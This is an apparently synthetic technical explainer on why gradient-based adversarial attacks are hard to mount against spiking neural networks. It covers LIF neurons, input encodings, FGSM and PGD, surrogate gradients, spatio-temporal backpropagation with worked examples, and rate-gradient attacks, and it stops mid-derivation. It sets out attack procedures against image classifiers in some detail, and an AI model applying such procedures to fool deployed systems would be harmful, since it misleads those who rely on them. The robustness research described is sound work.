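# Why Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks Are Hard to Mount Against Spiking Neural Networks

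## Spiking networks and how adversarial examples are found

In a spiking neural network (SNN), each unit keeps a running internal value, called its membrane potential, and sends either a 1 (a spike) or a 0 (no spike) at each of a series of time steps. In a conventional network, called an artificial neural network (ANN) in the literature, each unit sends a continuous value, such as 0.73, once per input. Because spikes are sparse, SNNs can run on little power, and chips such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi run them directly in hardware.

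SNNs classify images and recordings of movement, and like ANNs, they can make mistakes when the input is changed in small, carefully chosen ways. The usual way to find such a change is to compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input and follow it. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes three obstacles to doing this on an SNN. First, the gradient runs through time as well as through layers. Second, the gradient is continuous, while the input may consist of 0s and 1s. Third, the step function that decides whether a unit fires has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

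### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Nearly all the work on attacking SNNs uses the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, a unit that sums its input into a decaying potential, then fires and resets when the potential reaches a threshold. The model comes from neuroscience, where a differential equation describes it: input current charges the membrane, and the charge leaks away towards a resting level. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, derive the discrete version that computers simulate. A common form today, here in the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, is

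$$u_i^l[t] = \tau\, u_i^l[t-1]\,\bigl(1 - s_i^l[t-1]\bigr) + \sum_j w_{i,j}^{l-1}\, s_j^{l-1}[t]$$

$$s_i^l[t] = H\bigl(u_i^l[t] - \theta\bigr)$$

Here $u_i^l[t]$ is the membrane potential of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ at time step $t$, and $s_i^l[t]$ is its output, 0 or 1. The leak factor $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous potential carries over to the next step. The sum adds the spikes arriving from the layer below, each multiplied by a weight $w$. The second line is the firing function, where $H$ is a step function that outputs 1 if the potential is at or above the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1 - s_i^l[t-1])$ is the reset, which removes the old potential if the neuron fired at the previous step.

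For their networks on event data, Liang and colleagues set both the leak factor and the threshold to 0.3. If such a neuron receives a constant weighted input of 0.20, its potential goes 0.20, 0.26, 0.278 and levels off near 0.286, so it never fires. With an input of 0.25, the potential goes from 0.25 to 0.325, which is over the threshold. The neuron then fires and resets every second step, giving seven spikes in fifteen steps. Every constant input up to 0.21 produces the same output of zero spikes.

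Versions of the model differ in how they reset the potential after a spike. The version above uses a hard reset, which sets the old potential to zero. Neftci and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount after each spike, so a neuron that far overshot the threshold keeps some of the excess. They also make the incoming current decay at its own rate. In both versions, the potential at each step depends on the potential and output at the previous step, which makes an SNN a kind of recurrent network even when no connection loops back.

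To turn spikes into a classification, the output layer has one neuron per class and the network runs for $T$ time steps. The class is the one whose neuron fires most often. Liang and colleagues write the output as a vector of firing rates,

$$y_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_i^{\text{out}}[t],$$

to which they apply the same loss functions as in an ANN, such as mean squared error or cross-entropy. $T$ is small in practice: 10 to 60 in their experiments, 8 in those of Liu and colleagues. Some networks use a different readout. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) the output neurons do not spike at all. They accumulate potential, and their final potential divided by $T$ gives the prediction, so the last layer contains no step function.

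### What goes into the network

A photograph has no time dimension, so an SNN needs some way to spread it over $T$ steps. Direct encoding repeats the pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, at every step. The first layer then receives continuous numbers, and spikes appear only from that layer onwards. Poisson encoding draws random spikes. At each step, pixel $i$ with value $x_i$ produces a 1 with probability $x_i$ and a 0 otherwise, independently of the other steps. (Liang and colleagues call the same procedure Bernoulli sampling, which is the more accurate name.)

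Event data come from a dynamic vision sensor, a camera that records brightness changes at individual pixels instead of full pictures. Each event has a time, coordinates and a polarity, which indicates whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Software collects the events into a grid for each time step, with one channel per polarity. The grid can hold either the number of events at each pixel (an integer grid) or just a 1 where any event occurred and a 0 elsewhere (a binary grid). Most neuromorphic chips accept only binary grids, according to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). N-MNIST, an event-camera recording of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, has grids of 34 by 34 pixels and two channels. Over the 15 time steps that Liang and colleagues use, one digit becomes 34,680 zeros and ones.

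The input format determines which changes an attacker can make. Under direct encoding, the attacker can raise or lower pixel values by any small amount. The same holds for Poisson encoding if the attacker changes the image before the network draws the spikes, which shifts each pixel's firing probability. Attackers usually treat integer grids like images too, and add bounded perturbations to the counts. A binary grid doesn't allow small changes, because each entry can only flip between 0 and 1.

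| Input format | Received at each time step | What the attacker changes | Usual limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | the pixel values themselves | pixel values, continuously | largest change to any pixel |
| Poisson encoding | random 0s and 1s | pixel values before sampling, continuously | largest change to any pixel |
| Event data, integer grid | event counts | counts, treated as continuous | largest change to any entry |
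| Event data, binary grid | 0s and 1s | single entries, by flipping them | number of entries flipped |

### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction in the way an attacker wants. This roughly follows the definition from the US standards institute NIST (2025), whose taxonomy of attacks also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. For an SNN, white-box access covers the weights, the leak and the thresholds, but a deployed network may not include the stand-in derivative used in training (described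 below), because it doesn't need the derivative to classify inputs.

In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the network must output one particular class that the attacker has picked, which is harder. Formally, the untargeted attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit. *MPD-SGR* (2025), a work on defending SNNs, states the problem in the same terms that researchers use for ANNs:

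$$\max_{\delta}\; L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The choice of $p$ fixes what the budget measures. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single element, and a typical value for images is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. With $p = 0$ it is the number of elements changed, which suits binary grids. Liang and colleagues use a third measure, the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by the number of elements. An attacker may also shift spikes in time, as in the retiming attacks of *Time Is All It Takes* (2026), and then the natural thing to count is moved spikes. A budget of 0.08 under one of these measures has no simple equivalent under another, so success rates from different works are comparable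 only where the budgets match.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the classification as intended. Liang and colleagues count only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary errors do not inflate the figure. Other works report accuracy under attack, which is easy to confuse with ASR. If a network classifies 76 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 38 of those, the ASR is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 38%.

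### Following the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each element of the input, keeps only its signs, and moves every element by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

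$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to lower the loss for a desired class, so the label becomes that class and the plus sign becomes a minus.

Such a crude step works because many tiny changes add up. In a single linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by $\epsilon m n$. This grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the activation by about 96 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work. In 2014, one FGSM step with a generous budget of 0.25 produced an error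 rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits in a network that otherwise misclassified about 1% of them. The argument needs a gradient that describes how the output responds to small changes, which an ANN provides more or less by construction.

One large step overshoots where the loss surface bends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, which gives the basic iterative method (BIM):

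$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_k), y)\bigr)\bigr\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The clipping function keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels. Its changes were also finer, whereas a single step with a large budget covers an image in visible noise.

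Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, replaces the clipping with a projection $\Pi$ onto whatever set $S$ of perturbations the attacker may use:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\bigl(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\bigr)$$

When the budget limits how much each pixel can change, clipping and projection are equivalent. In practice, PGD differs because it can start from random points inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 such points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.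 Much of the field evaluates defences on that basis. However, their experiments covered ANNs on two image datasets. An attacker on an SNN has no exact gradient to give to PGD, so PGD may fail there for a reason that the conjecture does not cover.

Each iteration of BIM or PGD has three stages.

1. In the forward pass the attacker runs the network on the current input and reads off the prediction and the loss.
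2. In the backward pass the attacker carries the loss back through the network, layer by layer, to obtain the input gradient.
3. In the input update the attacker changes the input according to that gradient and checks the budget.

The first two stages of an attack are the same as in training, but the attack then updates the input instead of the weights. One backward pass gives the derivative for every input element at once, which is why attackers go to such trouble to get a gradient from an SNN. Without a gradient, they would have to change one element at a time and run the network to see the effect. For an N-MNIST digit, trying every flip once could take up to 34,680 forward passes.

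PGD can reduce an undefended SNN's accuracy to zero when the inputs are continuous and the gradient is usable. Liu and colleagues attacked an 11-layer SNN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. They tried several ways of computing the gradient and reported the strongest result. With direct encoding, accuracy fell from 90.85% to 0.00% under 50 steps of PGD. With Poisson encoding, it fell from 81.67% to 14.66%.

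Some of that difference comes from the randomness of the spikes. Changing a pixel by 8/255 alters the expected number of spikes over eight steps by at most a quarter of a spike, while the count for a mid-grey pixel varies by about 1.4 from draw to draw. The attacker's small shifts all push in the same direction across the image and the noise does not, so the perturbation still works, but less reliably. The noise also disturbs the attacker's gradient, so we cannot tell from the 14.66% alone whether the network is harder to fool or the attack is following a worse gradient.

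### How SNNs get their weights

There are two main routes to an accurate SNN. In conversion, engineers train an ANN and transfer its weights to spiking neurons, whose firing rates then approximate the continuous activations of the original. The training involves no time dimension, so it produces no gradient over time steps. In direct training they train the spiking network itself by gradient descent, which at first sight cannot work, because the firing function's derivative is zero wherever it exists. (Older local learning rules from neuroscience adjust each connection from the activity of the two neurons it joins. They give no input gradient either.)

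Direct training gets around this with a surrogate gradient, a made-up, non-zero derivative that replaces the firing function's true derivative during the backward pass. The forward pass keeps the real step function, so the network still computes with spikes. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a mathematical survey of SNNs, calls this arguably the most popular method of direct training. The surrogate that Liang and colleagues use is a rectangle:

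$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \begin{cases} 1/a & \text{if } |u - \theta| \le a/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On event data they set the width $a$ to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the derivative is 2 for any potential between 0.05 and 0.55 and zero outside. The neuron from the earlier calculation, stuck just below its threshold at 0.286, falls inside this window. A very small change to its input would leave its output at zero, so the true derivative is zero. The surrogate gives 2. This is wrong for a very small change but a fair guide to a somewhat larger one, since raising the input from 0.20 to 0.25 makes the neuron fire. Neftci and colleagues list other common shapes, including a triangle, an exponential and the derivative of a smooth S-shaped curve, all of which peak at the threshold and fall off on either side.

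A surrogate that is good enough for training also gives an attacker a first usable input gradient, because the backward pass can continue past the first layer's weights to the input. Most recent attacks target directly trained networks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* excludes converted networks because earlier work had already found them more vulnerable.

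### Where the obstacles arise

An attacker can run the forward pass without difficulty because it is ordinary use of the network. The backward pass is harder because the attacker has to carry the loss back through every time step as well as every layer, a procedure called backpropagation through time. The firing function's zero derivative also interferes with this pass and can make the whole input gradient zero, even with a surrogate derivative. The input update is difficult because gradients are continuous and inputs are binary, so the attacker has a list of fractional changes but can only flip entries between 0 and 1.

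## Computing the input gradient across layers and time steps

In an ANN that classifies photographs, the input gradient has the same shape as the photograph, with one number per pixel and colour channel. An SNN reads its input over $T$ time steps, and a spike that matters at one step may make no difference at another. Its input gradient therefore has one value per pixel, channel and time step:

$$G_j[t] = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j[t]}$$

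Here $x_j[t]$ is the value of input element $j$ (one pixel in one channel) at time step $t$. For Liang and colleagues, the first obstacle to an attack is obtaining this spatio-temporal gradient, because two established methods of setting an SNN's weights do not produce it.

Some spiking networks are trained with local learning rules. The best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron and weakens it when the order is reversed. STDP uses no loss at the output and no chain of derivatives from the output back to the input, so an attacker has no gradient computation from training to reuse.

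The other is conversion from an ANN. The ANN's gradients can show an attacker which pixels matter, but not at which time steps.

An attacker who knows the weights, leak and thresholds of a network of LIF neurons can compute its input gradient with a backward pass, however the network was trained, provided that a surrogate replaces the derivative of the firing function. In *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2017) developed this procedure, called spatio-temporal backpropagation (STBP), for training.

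### Spatio-temporal backpropagation

According to Wu and colleagues, earlier gradient methods for SNNs sent errors back through the layers but ignored time. To make the chain rule work across both layers and time steps, they rewrote the LIF neuron as a step-by-step update. They borrowed the idea from the long short-term memory network, a recurrent ANN whose units have a "forget gate" that sets how much of their memory to keep. In a LIF neuron, the leak and the reset together set how much is kept.

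A network in this form unrolls into $T$ copies of itself, one per time step. Each neuron's copy at step $t$ passes its remaining potential to the same neuron's copy at step $t+1$. The unrolled network has no loops, so an attacker can differentiate it like a very deep ANN.

In the LIF update, neuron $i$ in layer $l$ carries a potential of $\tau\, u_i^l[t]\,(1 - s_i^l[t])$ over to step $t+1$. The backward pass has to account for three paths along which the neuron's activity at step $t$ can affect the loss.

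When neuron $i$ fires, its spike changes the potential of every neuron $k$ in the layer above by the weight $w_{k,i}^{l}$. Backpropagation in an ANN uses only this path through the layers.

For the path through the leaking potential, the derivative of the carried-over amount with respect to $u_i^l[t]$ is $\tau(1 - s_i^l[t])$, which is $\tau$ if the neuron did not fire and 0 if it did.

The gradient passes through the reset because a spike at step $t$ erases the potential that would otherwise carry over. The derivative of this carried-over potential with respect to $s_i^l[t]$ is $-\tau u_i^l[t]$. The minus sign means that firing at step $t$ makes firing at the next step less likely.

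Adding up the paths gives two equations, which Liang and colleagues also use in their attack:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i^l[t]} = \sum_k w_{k,i}^{l}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k^{l+1}[t]} \;-\; \tau\, u_i^l[t]\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i^l[t+1]}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i^l[t]} = g\bigl(u_i^l[t]\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i^l[t]} \;+\; \tau\,\bigl(1 - s_i^l[t]\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i^l[t+1]}$$

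The function $g$ is the surrogate gradient. It replaces only the derivative of a spike with respect to the potential that caused it. All the other derivatives are exact.

The attacker applies the equations in this order:

1. Run the network forward for all $T$ steps and store every potential and every spike.
2. Begin at the output layer and the last step. The loss depends on the firing rates $y_i$, so each output spike receives $\frac{1}{T}\,\partial L/\partial y_i$ in place of the sum over a layer above. There is no step $T+1$, so the terms that refer to it are zero.
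3. Work down through the layers at step $T$, then do the same at step $T-1$, and continue back to step 1.
4. Multiply the results for the first layer by its weights, which gives $\partial L/\partial x_j[t] = \sum_i w_{i,j}^{0}\,\partial L/\partial u_i^1[t]$.

Training uses the same first three steps, then multiplies $\partial L/\partial u$ by the incoming spikes to find how to change the weights. The attacker instead multiplies $\partial L/\partial u$ by the weights to find how to change the input.

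The leak limits how far back in time the gradient can reach. Each step back along the leaking potential multiplies the gradient by the leak factor $\tau$. After three steps, 2.7% of a contribution remains with the leak of 0.3 that Liang and colleagues use on event data, compared with 97% for a leak of 0.99. A spike at any step reduces the gradient along this path to zero.

### One neuron by hand

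A numerical example with a single neuron illustrates all of this. The neuron has a leak of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and one input with a weight of 0.8. It receives the inputs 1, 1 and 0 over three time steps. The loss is the number of spikes it fires. The surrogate slope is 1 when the potential is within 0.5 of the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

In the forward pass, the potential starts at 0.8, which is below the threshold. Half of that carries over, so the second input brings the potential to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the neuron fires. The reset then clears the potential, and with no third input it stays at 0.

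The backward pass starts at step 3, where the potential is 1 away from the threshold. This is outside the surrogate's window, so the gradient is 0. At step 2, the potential of 1.2 is inside the window. An extra spike would add 1 to the loss, and no gradient flows back from step 3, so $\partial L/\partial u[2] = 1$. Multiplying by the weight gives an input gradient of 0.8 at step 2.

The gradient at step 1 includes both paths through time. A spike at step 1 would add 1 to the count but remove 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from the potential at step 2, for a net contribution of 0.6. The leaking potential contributes another 0.5, because half of any extra charge survives to step 2. The total is 1.1, and multiplying by the weight gives 0.88.

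| Step | Input | Potential | Spike | Surrogate slope | $\partial L/\partial s$ | $\partial L/\partial u$ | Input gradient | True change in spike count if the input flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.88 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from rerunning the neuron with one input flipped each time. Without the first input, the potential goes 0, 0.8, 0.4 and the neuron never fires. Without the second, it goes 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and the neuron again never fires. Adding a third input raises the last potential only to 0.8, so the spike count stays at one. Flipping a 1 to a 0 lowers the input by one unit, so the gradient predicts changes of −0.88, −0.8 and 0, while the true changes are −1, −1 and 0. The exact derivative is 0 for all three inputs.

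If the attacker leaves out the reset path, the gradient for the first input becomes (1 + 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2 instead of 0.88. The larger value includes both an extra spike at step 1 and extra charge at step 2, but the neuron can't have both. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.25, the neuron fires at step 1, resets, and reaches only 0.8 at step 2, so it still fires once, just at an earlier step.

A backward pass that leaves out time entirely can miss an important input. For example, a neuron with a leak of 0.9, a weight of 0.4 and the same threshold and surrogate receives three inputs of 1. Its potential is 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, so it fires only at step 3. The first potential is outside the surrogate's window, so a backward pass through the layers alone gives the first input a gradient of 0, even though removing that input would prevent the spike. STBP gives the same input a gradient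 of 0.44, all of which comes through the leaking potential.

### Trial and error

The earliest attacks on SNNs did not use this gradient. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018) attacked a two-layer network whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with their potential. The inputs were 16-by-16-pixel handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, usually presented over 16 time steps. The attack changed one spike per iteration, trying every permitted change and keeping the one that most increased the likelihood of a chosen wrong class. With 256 pixels and 16 time steps, choosing each change could take 4,096 trials.

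The search worked well on this small problem. With two classes and eight time steps, flipping 10 of the 2,048 input entries reduced accuracy to 45%, slightly below chance. The smooth firing probability probably helped, because every trial flip changes the likelihood at least a little. In a network with a hard threshold, the output firing rates are multiples of $1/T$, so a single flip can leave the loss unchanged. A search that tries one flip at a time then has no basis for choosing between candidates.

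In *Is Spiking Secure?*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) changed the image before its conversion to spikes. Their black-box attack needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights. The algorithm tries raising and lowering each pixel in a small window and records the effect on the gap between the target class's probability and the highest probability of any other class. It keeps changing pixels to widen this gap until the total change reaches a limit. Changes count less toward the limit where the brightness varies a lot, since people are less likely to notice them there. They attacked a spiking deep belief network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. In this older design, layers learn one at a time and mostly without labels. They found that the altered images remained inconspicuous but did not always fool the network.

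Both methods measure the true effect of each change, which a surrogate gradient only estimates, but they require many forward passes. Liang and colleagues estimate that an iteration of trial and error takes one forward pass per candidate when the attacker flips spikes, and two per candidate when the attacker raises and lowers pixels. An iteration of a gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which is a common rule of thumb, the gradient iteration takes about as long as three forward passes, while trying every flip on an N-MNIST digit takes 34,680.

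### Gradients from a copied network

Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, obtained a gradient cheaply by computing it in a different network. They wanted to avoid what they called the "non-trivial operations" of differentiating a spiking model. Their attack has four stages:

1. Build an ANN with the same layers as the SNN and overwrite its weights with those of the trained SNN.
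2. Turn the image into a random spike train by Poisson encoding, then average the spikes over time to get back a single value per pixel.
3. Compute the input gradient for this averaged image in the ANN and apply FGSM or an iterative version of it.
4. Give the resulting image to the SNN.

Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass, and neither involves time steps. But the copied ANN has no leak, reset or threshold, so its gradient is that of a network that behaves differently from the victim. The gradient also has only one value per pixel, so the method is unsuitable for event data unless the attacker first converts the events into an image.

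On CIFAR-10, one FGSM step with this method and a budget of 8/255 still lowered the accuracy of a directly trained SNN by 35.5 percentage points and that of a converted SNN by 43.5 points. Sharmin and colleagues concluded that direct training makes a network more robust, and suggested that the randomness of spiking was the reason. How well the ANN's gradient approximates each SNN's gradient may also explain part of the difference. A converted SNN is built to imitate an ANN with the same weights, so the approximation should be better for it than for a network trained with leak and reset.

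Liang and colleagues later compared this attack with their own, which uses STBP gradients. The figures below are the percentage points of accuracy that each attack removed on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Untargeted, STBP gradient | Untargeted, copied weights | Targeted, STBP gradient | Targeted, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.47 | 37.50 | 19.16 | 20.00 |
| 16/255 | 72.46 | 62.50 | 42.36 | 37.50 |
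| 32/255 | 76.67 | 75.00 | 65.58 | 52.50 |
| 64/255 | 76.86 | 77.00 | 71.48 | 63.00 |

The STBP attack does better in most rows, and the untargeted attacks are about equal at 64/255. Liang and colleagues' network started at about 77% accuracy and had almost none left at 64/255, so the tie there does not mean that the two gradients are equally good.

The other rows are only rough evidence too. Liang and colleagues read the copied-weights figures off a plot, and the two attacks targeted different networks. The SNN that Sharmin and colleagues trained directly started at 87.1% accuracy. The copied-weights attack took at most seven steps, while the STBP attack could take up to 25. The perturbation budgets may not match either, since Sharmin and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel, while Liang and colleagues' algorithm limits an average over all pixels. The 13-point advantage at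 8/255 is consistent with a better gradient, but more iterations or a weaker network could also produce it.

Later results show more clearly that STBP gives an attacker a usable gradient. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding et al., 2023) used STBP as the baseline for a new attack based on firing rates. They attacked an 11-layer, directly trained SNN with direct encoding, which classified 93.06% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a single FGSM step using the STBP gradient succeeded 86.28% of the time. Five steps of PGD raised this to 99.49%.

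### Averaging over time for images

The victim networks in these CIFAR-10 experiments take images as input, so an attacker cannot change the input at one time step without changing it at the others. The attacker therefore has to combine the $T$ gradients for each pixel into one.

Under direct encoding this follows from the chain rule. The same pixel value $x_j$ enters the network at every step, so its total effect is the sum of its effects at each step:

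$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j[t]}$$

Dividing by $T$ turns the sum into an average. FGSM and PGD use only the sign, so for them the two are equivalent.

Poisson encoding converts each pixel to spikes by a random draw, which has no derivative. But the expected number of spikes per step equals the pixel value, so raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the expected input at each step by 0.01. Bu and colleagues therefore set the derivative of the encoder to 1. This is a straight-through estimator, which uses a discrete operation in the forward pass and treats it as smooth in the backward pass.

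Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues had already computed the same gradient differently in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020). In this second study, they ran the backward pass in the SNN itself with a surrogate gradient, instead of copying the weights into an ANN as before. They summed the gradients at the first layer's potentials over all time steps, then passed the sum back through that layer's weights to the image. Bu and colleagues note that the two calculations are mathematically equivalent.

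Liang and colleagues also average over time, but they first convert the gradient at each step to −1, 0 or 1, the format their attack needs for binary inputs.

If the three inputs in the one-neuron example were Poisson draws from a single pixel, the attacker would average 0.88, 0.8 and 0 to get 0.56, and would darken the pixel to reduce the spike count. Averaging discards the timing, so a pixel whose early spikes raise the loss and whose late spikes lower it can end up with a gradient near zero. This does not weaken an attack on images, because changing the pixel cannot affect the early spikes alone. With event data, the attacker can flip entries at individual steps, and so keeps all $T$ gradient values.

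Randomness is a bigger problem under Poisson encoding. Each backward pass computes the gradient for one random draw of spikes, but the network classifies the altered image using a new draw. When Bu and colleagues attacked a Poisson-encoded network over 16 time steps, five steps of PGD with the STBP gradient succeeded on 51.90% of images, compared with 54.98% for a single FGSM step. Under direct encoding, the extra steps helped considerably.

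### The memory cost

STBP must keep the whole forward pass in memory because both of its equations use the potential or the spike of every neuron at every time step. Bu and colleagues list this among its drawbacks. In the smaller network that Sharmin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 in 2020, the first layer has 64 filters, so a 32-by-32-pixel image needs 65,536 neurons. At four bytes per value, storing that layer's potentials for one image takes about 26 megabytes over 100 time steps, the number they used for direct training. Storing them for the 2,500 steps that their converted networks ran would take about 655 megabytes.

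Direct training needs the same amount of memory per image and usually processes many images at once, so anyone with enough memory to train a network this way also has enough to attack it. Backpropagating through thousands of time steps is more difficult. Researchers have looked for versions of the training procedure that use less memory and time, as in *Towards Memory- and Time-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023). An attacker can also backpropagate through average firing rates, which do not require a separate record for each step.

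### Where the obstacle remains

Computing a gradient through time is no longer a major difficulty for directly trained networks, because their training already computes nearly all of it. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* states that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples crafted by STBP.

The code is now routine as well. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) implements its surrogate, which it calls standard, as a custom function in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine learning library. Once the function is defined, PyTorch automatically computes gradients through the leak and the reset, and an attacker only has to request the gradient for the input as well as the weights. Researchers can also use a ready-made SNN library such as SpikingJelly, as *Quantifying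 How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) does.

Conversion offers little protection. Bu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the original ANN. In 2020, Sharmin and colleagues attached a surrogate to converted networks and attacked them directly. The remaining difficulty is the memory needed for long runs, which shrinks as newer conversion methods need fewer time steps.

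Computing a useful input gradient is most likely to remain difficult for networks trained by STDP and other local rules, the subject of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025). An attacker who has the weights can use a surrogate gradient on these networks too, but has less reason to trust it. In direct training, following the surrogate gradient lowered the loss, which shows that the gradient carries useful information about that network, but local learning provides no such test. An attacker who has only a neuromorphic chip and cannot read its weights or potentials cannot differentiate the network, and must train a substitute or go back to trial and error.

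## Attacks that use firing rates in place of spike times

STBP sends the gradient back through every time step because the timing of a spike might matter. If it doesn't, most of that work is unnecessary. The Rate Gradient Approximation attack (RGA), which Bu and colleagues introduced in 2023, depends on this argument:

1. Trained SNNs pass information between layers mainly through firing rates, meaning the share of time steps at which each neuron fires.
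2. An attacker can therefore learn how to change the input from a gradient that links average rates in one layer to average rates in the next.
3. Such a gradient has no chain of derivatives from one time step to another, so it cannot fade or explode along that chain.

### The shuffling test

Bu and colleagues tested the claim about firing rates by replacing every neuron in several trained 11-layer networks with one that sends out its spikes in random order. This shuffling preserves the number of spikes that each neuron sends but destroys any information in their order. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in percent. A neuron with a leak factor of 1 does not leak, which makes it an integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron.

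| Data | Training | Time steps | Leak factor | Accuracy before shuffling | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | conversion from an ANN | 16 | 1.0 | 93.25 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 1.0 | 93.06 | 92.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.9 | 93.03 | 92.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.5 | 91.48 | 91.23 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | STBP | 10 | 0.9 | 77.00 | 75.40 |

These networks hardly use spike order, even though STBP could have trained them to use it. Yu, Liu and colleagues later built a training method on the same premise. The method works mostly with averaged activity and makes little use of detailed derivatives over time.

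However, neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR10-DVS contains much useful timing information. A network using direct encoding receives the same CIFAR-10 pixels at every time step. CIFAR10-DVS consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the class still depends on what the picture shows, not how it moves.

SNNs trained on speech, by contrast, can use spike timing. *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025) reports this for networks trained with surrogate gradients on spike recordings of spoken digits and commands. One version of the digits dataset contains no spike-count information, so the digits can be distinguished only by timing. Reversing the recordings in time also made the networks less accurate, although reversal leaves every spike count unchanged. A network like this would probably fail the shuffling test.

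The test also used ordinary images, most of which a good network classifies by a wide margin. An attack pushes an image towards the boundary between two classes, where a small timing effect could determine which class the network predicts.

### Deriving the rate gradient

Let $r_i^l$ be the firing rate of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. The neuron's average input current is the weighted sum of the firing rates in the layer below, plus a constant bias $b$:

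$$I_i^l = \sum_j w_{i,j}^{l-1}\, r_j^{l-1} + b_i^l$$

The chain rule then needs only one step per layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j^{l-1}} = \sum_i w_{i,j}^{l-1}\,\frac{\partial r_i^l}{\partial I_i^l}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i^l}$$
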